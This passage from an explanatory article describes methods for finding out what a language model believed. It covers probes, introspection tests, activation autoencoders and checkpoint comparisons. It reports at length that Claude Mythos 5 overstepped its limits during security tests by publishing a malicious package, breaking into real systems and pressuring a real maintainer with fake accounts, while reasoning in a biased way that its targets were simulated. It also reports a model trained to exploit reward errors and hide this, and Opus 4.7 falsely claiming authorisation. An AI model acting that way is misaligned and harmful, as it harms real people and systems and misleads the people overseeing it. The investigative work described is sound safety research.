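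Another useful test of the probe would use offices that changed hands shortly before A's training text ended, such as that of British prime minister, which passed from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer in July 2024. If the probe still scores the former holders higher, it is probably measuring how often texts name them, and its result for Scholz would be worth little.

A probe fitted to one version of a model may work on others. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00. But when the threshold was set so that only 1 per cent of false statements passed as true, the probe classified just half of the true statements as true in the median model. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore be unreliable on a single statement about Merz.

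### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator could also continue the June conversation and ask A, "Did you know that Merz had taken office?" A would compute a new reply from the transcript and the question, with no stored memory of having answered. Later tokens can draw on the activations at earlier ones, so the reply may reflect A's state when it wrote "Scholz". But it may equally be what an assistant would plausibly say after a wrong answer. The question also supplies Merz's name, which A may not have represented when it first answered.

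In a fresh conversation without the transcript, A has no access to the earlier activations. If B were given the transcript, it would compute its own activations, so its explanation of the answer would be a guess about another model.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models can report on their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counted a self-report as introspective only if it was accurate, would have been different had the state been different, and was not something the model could infer from its own earlier output. The model also had to register the state internally before putting it into words, but the experiments gave only indirect evidence of this.

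To control the internal state, the researchers used concept injection. They recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing that word. They then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, often before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Anthropic's production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

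A positive report in this experiment is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. If half of the trials contained an injection, the chance of one after a denial would still be 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent. Similarly, the investigator would learn little if A denied having known about Merz. It's also uncertain whether the 20 per cent rate applies to facts, since noticing an unusual concept is a different task from reporting whether one knew something.

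Another experiment is closer to the chancellor case. The researchers forced a model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If they had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept only during the later question had no similar effect. The later answer thus depended partly on the model's earlier state, as a real memory would, but the reason it gave was false. If A said it had meant to write "Scholz", that could be informative even though its explanation might be invented.

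Later work at Anthropic favoured reading activations over asking follow-up questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A model asked a follow-up question can combine clues that it had not combined when it first answered, and it may not answer honestly. In the chancellor case, A might infer from the February election result that Merz must have taken office, and then say that it had known.

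### Turning activations into text

The alternative that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The reconstructor R receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average error:

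L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The two models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote when asked what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure success as the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and the finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

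One of their cases is a small version of the question about A. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

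In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and the descriptions helped them find some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

Anthropic also tested autoencoders in an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for those without an autoencoder.

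The descriptions often contain false details. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 24 per cent of claims about its details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. An investigator can check claims about the text against the transcript, but has no such record for checking claims about what A believed.

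An autoencoder can also achieve good reconstruction while making mostly inaccurate claims about the text. In a 2026 experiment, other researchers trained two autoencoders on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one starting from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first recovered 70 per cent of the variation and the second 68 per cent. Only 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims about the text were accurate, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning, and only 0.7 per cent of the second's were.

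The false descriptions may have worked because they usually still quoted the last word correctly and stayed on a related theme, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. The experiment used one small model and relatively little training text, and its ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's. It still shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

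A description of A's June activations could also mention Merz even if they contained no trace of him, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of A and may have information about him in its own weights. The investigator could look for this by checking whether the verbaliser still mentions Merz when run on activations from unrelated questions about German politics. If a description doesn't mention Merz, that is only weak evidence that the activations didn't represent him. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test, yet even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

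### Whether a model believes what its prompt says

If A answered from a 2024 handbook, it may have believed the handbook or merely gone along with it. Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) studied this kind of question in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They put false statements in a labelled field of the system prompt and asked Qwen3-8B questions that depended on them. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the statement without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. On simple questions, the unmodified model's belief rate was only 0.09. When it went along with a statement, it nearly always cited the prompt.

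The researchers then tried to train a version that would believe whatever the field contained. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, along with news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated each fact as true. During training, they placed each document after the labelled field containing its fact. The belief rate for facts that had not appeared in training rose to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

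They also challenged the models twice, the second time by saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source raised the trained model's rate to 55 per cent.

Because training can change behaviour without changing belief, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts mid-network activations into a ranking of the words they point towards. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words at the end of the labelled field meant "false", "wrong" or something similar. The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.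 The original model therefore seems to have registered the false statements as false even when it used them, whereas the trained model shows almost no sign of this.

The readout is better at distinguishing the two models than at predicting whether a particular fact will survive the challenges. Within the trained model, it had no clear relation to which facts survived (a correlation of 0.03). After the additional reward training, the correlation was −0.37, so facts with a stronger sign of falsity survived less often.

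If A's activations showed such a signal while it processed the statement that Scholz was chancellor, that would suggest A had information contradicting it. A weak signal would be ambiguous, since A might have accepted the handbook's claim or might never have learned that the chancellor had changed.

The reward training also gives a reason to doubt a model's account of its sources. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe the fact any more deeply. If A had similar training, it could present a name from the handbook as its own knowledge.

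### Testing whether information caused the answer

Finding information about Merz in A's activations does not show that A used it. To test that, the investigator replays the conversation, changes some activations and lets the rest of the network run as usual. There are several ways to make the change:

- Erasure removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction w, giving h′ = h − (w · h/‖w‖²)w.
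- Steering adds a vector v at a chosen strength α, giving h′ = h + αv.
- Patching replaces the activations with those from another run, for instance one without the handbook instruction.

The investigator then compares the probabilities of "Scholz" and "Merz" before and after the change. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, because any large change can alter an answer.

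Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to construct such changes. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested it was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the original activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

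That result could mean only that adding "mouse" to the activations makes the model say "mouse". Another test avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference at a single token of the prompt. This increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the change must have worked through the model's representation of what the prompt rewarded. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

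In the chancellor case, adding a strong "Merz" vector would probably make A answer Merz whether or not it had used that information in June, so erasing or altering something already in the activations is a better test of what A used. If erasure has no effect, the information may still have mattered, because A may hold a second copy elsewhere or use it at a different layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rhyme activations instead of steering them, nothing changed in Opus 4.6. The same procedure consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they worked at the layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

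Suppose A gave Merz a probability of 0.01 with the handbook instruction in place, and erasing A's representation of the instruction raises that probability to 0.8, while random changes of the same size have little effect. The investigator would have good evidence that A could have named Merz in June and that the instruction kept it from doing so.

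## Two investigations of what Claude Mythos 5 believed during security tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, each disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people or companies during a security test. Both then investigated whether the model had believed its targets were simulated. The answer is still debatable, even though they had the original model and transcripts with its full reasoning, which is more than most investigators will have.

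Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data.

### The package upload

An outside company built the first test for Anthropic. The instructions told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model reached the internet at about the 30th of its roughly 1,880 actions. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software, and to wait for a user in the exercise to install it. It succeeded at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 entered a real security company's database using login details that one of them leaked.

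If PyPI had been simulated, publishing the package would have been a plausible way to solve the exercise. How we judge the model therefore depends heavily on whether it believed PyPI was simulated.

On 30 July Anthropic said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they belonged to the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave the same explanation. Anthropic had based this explanation on the model's reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. The company now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

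### Recorded reasoning and follow-up questions

The researchers first read what the model had written between actions. At action 81, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. At action 82, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The model clearly treated a tool result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 per cent. It described 72 per cent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 per cent were real. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places it said its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, though never while considering a harmful action.

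Models don't write down everything that influences them, so Mythos 5 may have had doubts that don't appear in its reasoning. To look for such doubts, the researchers cut the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though it had seen far more evidence by then that the internet was real.

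The share of answers acknowledging real effects then rose again, for a reason unrelated to new evidence. When a transcript becomes too long for the model's context window, the software compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. After the second compaction, near action 1,690, the share jumped from near zero to about 40 per cent.

The answers also varied with how and when the researchers asked. The share acknowledging harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The share was slightly lower just after dangerous actions (13 per cent) than after others (17 per cent). Anthropic describes both effects as small, and warns that the model often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one about the internet.

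When the model admitted some possibility of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2 per cent or less.

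Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That follows only if the model's belief stayed the same from one answer to the next. A model whose confidence changes whenever someone questions it could answer honestly both times and still contradict itself. But the question had given the model no new evidence about its target, so a drop in probability was unjustified even if both answers were honest.

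### Resampling with altered evidence

Resampling doesn't require the investigator to trust the model's account of itself. Anthropic resampled from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers altered the preceding tool result, or added a new one, so that it contained signs of either a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or a simulation. They then let the model continue for five turns, while another Claude model made up the results of its actions.

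At action 67, signs of a real system led the model to write that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. It acted outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45 per cent of continuations with or without these signs. In one continuation, the model wrote that PyPI's index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

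At the end of each continuation, the researchers also asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. Across both starting points, the model acknowledged that they might in 10 per cent of unaltered continuations, 17 per cent of those with signs of a real system and 3 per cent of those with signs of a simulation. The error bars for the first two figures overlap, so signs of a real system made Mythos 5 much more likely to mention that the internet might be real, but only slightly more likely, if at all, to acknowledge that its actions might affect real people or systems.

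Stronger statements did change its behaviour. When the researchers added a line to the tool result saying the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of these continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect weakened within three turns. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since, and never without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also have affected how it read new evidence.

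The edited transcripts in these experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each continuation also starts from what the model had already done, so some of the misbehaviour may continue earlier misbehaviour. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs. A classifier that is too strict or too lenient affects every condition, so Anthropic puts more trust in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

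### The same evidence without its context

The researchers then showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool result without the rest of the transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1 per cent during the run.

Those two figures exaggerate the difference, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore. The 72 per cent of results that the model positively described as simulated give a fairer comparison. If both percentages cover the same set of results, the overlap must be at least:

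79 + 72 − 100 = 51 per cent

So for at least half of the results, Mythos 5 wrote during the run that they were simulated but judged them real when it saw them alone.

The model in the run had one good reason for scepticism that the fresh instances lacked, since its instructions had ruled out internet access. But that reason should have counted for less as evidence accumulated. If the model began with a 1 per cent chance that the internet was real, and each new sign was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, seven independent signs would multiply the odds by 2⁷, or 128, and raise the chance to about 56 per cent. The signs in the transcript were not fully independent, because anyone able to simulate one website convincingly could perhaps simulate hundreds. Even so, the model should not have become more confident that it was in a simulation, although its answers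 suggest it did.

This comparison and the resampling are the main reasons to reject the July claim. The model's reasoning had not changed since July, but Anthropic had learned that the same model interpreted the same evidence differently outside the run, and that evidence strong enough to change what it wrote often did not change its actions.

### Why Anthropic called the activation evidence weak

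Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's activations. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated without any hedging, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text.

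The other tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. At 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the description mentioned "a real Stripe Checkout page".

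The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them, or 4 per cent, the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, for instance "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

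The company considers these results inconclusive on their own, because autoencoders can invent details and the template lens scores only single words. The effects are also small, and the word "real" is ambiguous, since a description of a real Stripe page might mean only that the page loaded and worked.

The word "real" may also have come from the autoencoder itself. The autoencoder starts as a copy of Mythos 5, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of these tool results to be real. Running the autoencoder on similar pages from exercises that were in fact simulated would show how often it labels those real too.

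### The code submission in AISI's test

The second incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

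The model had called the people it targeted "personas". AISI was more cautious in August than Anthropic had been in July. AISI's *Incident Report* said the institute could not yet be certain when the model understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with a modified form of resampling:

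1. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and produced the usual compaction summary.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results.
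5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

They ran 25 continuations with no additions and 25 more at each even number of additions up to 16. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared a further attack. An investigator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above 89 per cent.

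The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 31 per cent. In one of the three, its reasoning included a remark that statements in the summary contradicted each other. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

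Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

The gap doesn't show that Mythos 5 had the harm in mind when it attacked, because the answers came from a separate continuation and the question raised the subject of harm. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In many runs, the models may never have considered the harm, even though they could access the information.

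Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's most common argument, in 90 per cent of its answers, was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. In 17 per cent of answers, the model argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger. This assumes that the attack was the intended solution. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the correct year.

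Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than the other models, including less capable ones. The researchers infer that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which wanting to complete the task affects which conclusions seem justified.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was human and arguments for that conclusion were therefore more likely to be valid. A model that answers correctly also has little reason to argue for a simulation, so the count of bad arguments partly measures how often a model gave the wrong answer. A stronger sign of bias is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as it continued the task, even with all 16 pieces of information in its summary. Anthropic had found the same increase in the other incident.

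### Where the two reports differ

Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the target was real stopped it from taking its original route in Anthropic's experiment, but up to 16 additions to the same effect did not stop it in AISI's. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the run | Before the model committed to the upload | Just before it submitted the code |
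| Place of the new information | The latest tool result | A summary of earlier work |
| Length of the continuation | Five turns | Up to 50 turns |
| What counted as continuing | Uploading the package by the original route | Any attack on the maintainer, attempted attack or preparation for one |

Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that timing is an important part of the explanation. If three turns can cut the effect of an explicit instruction by more than half, information from a summary could easily lose its influence over 50 turns. The stage of the run may matter too, because Mythos 5 had already worked on the attack on the maintainer for many steps. Neither team ran the other's procedure on its own incident, a test that would show how much each difference contributes.

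The reports also explain the better behaviour of newer models differently. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios, counted only attempts to deliver malicious code, and found rates of 60 per cent for Mythos 5, 1 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

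Anthropic thinks changes in training probably caused the reduction in biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better training from that of a better ability to recognise tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of these runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes the cause of the reduction as the point on which the two organisations disagree.

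In Anthropic's simulated runs, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the systems and the people were real. In 76 per cent of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Asking only whether a model thought it was in a simulation is therefore too coarse, because the model could correctly conclude that it had reached the real GitHub and still persuade itself that the maintainer was fake.

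### Looking for the cause in training

To find out where the biased reasoning had come from, Anthropic first tested models from the Claude 4 series onward in 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and had another model score the bias from 1 to 10. Most earlier models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Mythos 5 was no more biased on this measure than most older models, but it was far more willing to take harmful actions in the simulated exercise, so bias alone probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

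The company then used language models to search records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's early episodes and 2.0 per cent of its late ones. In a typical example, the model decided that breaking a rule didn't matter because the tests would not check for it.

In a much rarer behaviour, and the one closest to the incident, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, mostly when it was operating websites or applications. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. In the related groups of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 per cent early in training to 0.14 per cent late in training.

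If training had consistently rewarded this excuse, the rate should have risen. This counts against a suggestion by Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to the training data, that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. But training could have had a less direct effect. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that many such tasks taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

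A controlled comparison provides the best causal evidence. One version of the model started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, which had an average bias score of 5.2, and received more training on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. That version scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had tried early tasks of this kind in one version of Mythos 5 but released a version trained without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

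The comparison shows what would have reduced the bias but doesn't explain how it arose, and Anthropic reports no single root cause. The search of training records can't establish the cause either. A classifier can find episodes that resemble the incident, but those episodes may not have contributed to it, and tasks that look unrelated could have contributed more.

Anthropic studied a fourth incident in less depth. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's computer during a test by the same partner. The company missed the run in its first search and found it only in August. It also considered the case less informative because the checkpoint belonged to an older model trained on a significantly different mix of tasks.

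A preliminary reading suggests the checkpoint made a different mistake. It never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, but a software fault prevented it.

### Knowledge, indifference or no settled belief

Most of the evidence that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real shows only that it could have known. Fresh instances recognised the signs in individual results, but the model may not have made the same inferences during the run. Just after it committed to the upload, 88 per cent of answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. These answers come closer to its state at the time, but it could have acknowledged the possibility while considering it unlikely. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading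 in its reasoning.

Indifference is harder to rule out, because an action reveals only how a model's confidence and its concern about harm combine. Suppose a model proceeds whenever:

p × H < V

Here p is the model's probability that the target is real, H is the weight it gives to harming a real target, and V is the weight it gives to finishing the task. If V is half of H, the model proceeds at any p below 0.5. Evidence that raises p from 0.05 to 0.4 would change what the model writes but not what it does, while an explicit statement that the host is real could raise p to 0.99 and stop it. A model that cares somewhat about harm and takes large risks with other people's systems, which Anthropic calls recklessness, would therefore reproduce Anthropic's resampling results.

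AISI's results are harder to fit to that model. After 16 additions, Mythos 5 said that it would be harming a real person, so p should have been high, but it attacked every time. Complete indifference to harm would explain the attacks, but not why Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in Anthropic's experiment and looked for a simulated one.

The results fit best if Mythos 5 had no settled belief about whether its targets were real. A belief should guide answers and actions consistently, but Mythos 5's answers changed with compaction, a promise of privacy or a request to explain a previous answer, while its actions often stayed the same. The same methods can also detect a more consistent state, as in a related incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. In follow-up answers, Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but 75 per cent of the time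 that it had authorisation. More evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it interacted with the site (69 per cent before, 67 per cent after). A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's stated beliefs largely predicted what would stop it, although it gave up its claim of authorisation whenever the researchers asked who had granted it.

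Mythos 5 may have been in a definite state at each step, even without a settled belief over the whole run. Anthropic's experiments on an unreleased research model of similar ability suggest how this could happen. During another test, that model had broken into an outside company's system and then stopped when it recognised the company. When the researchers replayed this moment, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of continuations. It always stopped if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

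If Mythos 5 worked in the same way, the sentence "this is a simulation" helped cause the next action and was not just an excuse written after the decision. This holds even though the model had reached that belief by biased reasoning and might have dropped it if someone had asked the right question. July's claim would then be partly right about individual steps, but wrong to treat the belief as an honest mistake that explained the whole attack.

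## Using saved checkpoints to date a piece of knowledge

If the developer has deleted A, nobody can replay the chancellor answer. But an investigator may still be able to question checkpoints saved before and after A. Their answers show roughly when in training the model learned that Merz was chancellor, and therefore whether A probably had that information.

### Bracketing a fact between two checkpoints

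The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the wording of the question and list the candidate answers, here Merz and Scholz.
2. Put the question to each checkpoint in turn and record the probability of each candidate.
3. Find the neighbouring checkpoints between which the preferred answer changes.
4. Use the record of the data order to look up which documents the model read between them.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) followed small models in this way during training on Wikipedia. They saved 42 checkpoints per training run, turned every candidate answer into a full statement ("The capital of Uganda is ..."), and ranked the statements by the probability the model gave them. Testing all 42 checkpoints on their largest set of questions took about a day on one GPU, so the measurement takes little compute for small models once the checkpoints exist.

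Suppose A was the model at step 470,000 of its training run, and the developer kept only a checkpoint every 20,000 steps. The investigator might find these probabilities:

| Training step | Merz | Scholz |
|---|---|---|
| 420,000 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 440,000 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 460,000 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 480,000 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 500,000 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The difference d = log P(Merz) − log P(Scholz) is positive when the model gives Merz the higher probability. It rises from −0.66 at step 460,000 to 0.89 at step 480,000. A lies between these two checkpoints, and d changes sign somewhere in the same interval, so the checkpoints do not show which name A favoured. If A had been the model at step 490,000, the checkpoints on both sides of it would have favoured Merz. An answer of Scholz would then suggest the handbook instruction or an unlucky sample rather than missing information.

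The bracket gives a position in the training run, not a calendar date. Developers often shuffle their training text, so a model may train on a report from May 2025 before one from 2022. The bracket still shortens the list of documents the model could have learned the fact from, but that list can be long. In one set of small models that trained on about 32,600 tokens per step, 20,000 steps cover roughly 650 million tokens.

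### Facts that come and go

A model may answer a question correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, so Christoph and colleagues doubt that there is a clear yes-or-no definition of having learned a fact.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured these changes in models whose training data they knew completely. They labelled mentions of over seven million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, then trained 12 models on it, so they could look up which training steps included text mentioning any two entities together. Every 20,000 steps, they tested their one-billion-parameter model on questions from PopQA, a set that covers both famous and obscure subjects. Among the facts covered in each interval's training data, they counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it changed from right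 to wrong.

The model forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and learned 8 per cent of those that had appeared together in only one to ten. Overall, it both learned and forgot frequent facts most often. It learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. Learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries, and between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion. These weak models answered only about 7 per cent of all PopQA questions correctly, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial assistant.

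Overall accuracy conceals most of this movement. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) splits it up:

change in accuracy = share of questions that went from wrong to right − share that went from right to wrong

A model whose accuracy rises from 60 to 62 per cent between checkpoints may have learned to answer 12 per cent of the questions and lost the ability to answer another 10 per cent. Training loss is no better a guide to which facts the model knows. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model that trained on the same documents 100 times. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although its prediction error on the documents did not rise again.

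Even this kind of count misses a fact that the model lost and relearned within one interval. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that in every 1,000 steps a model has a 2 per cent chance of losing a fact it knows and a 20 per cent chance of relearning one it has lost. If it knows the fact at two checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, there is a 27 per cent chance that it lost the fact at some point between them, and about an 8 per cent chance that it lacked the fact exactly halfway. With rates like these, two neighbouring checkpoints that agree would be good but not conclusive evidence about A.

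Changes in an answer between checkpoints can also be informative. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often an answer switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints, then gave the final model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", before asking the question. The more often an answer had switched during training, the more likely the final model was to give the false one. If the checkpoints around A keep switching between Merz and Scholz, the 2024 handbook could probably have influenced A more easily than if they all strongly favor Merz.

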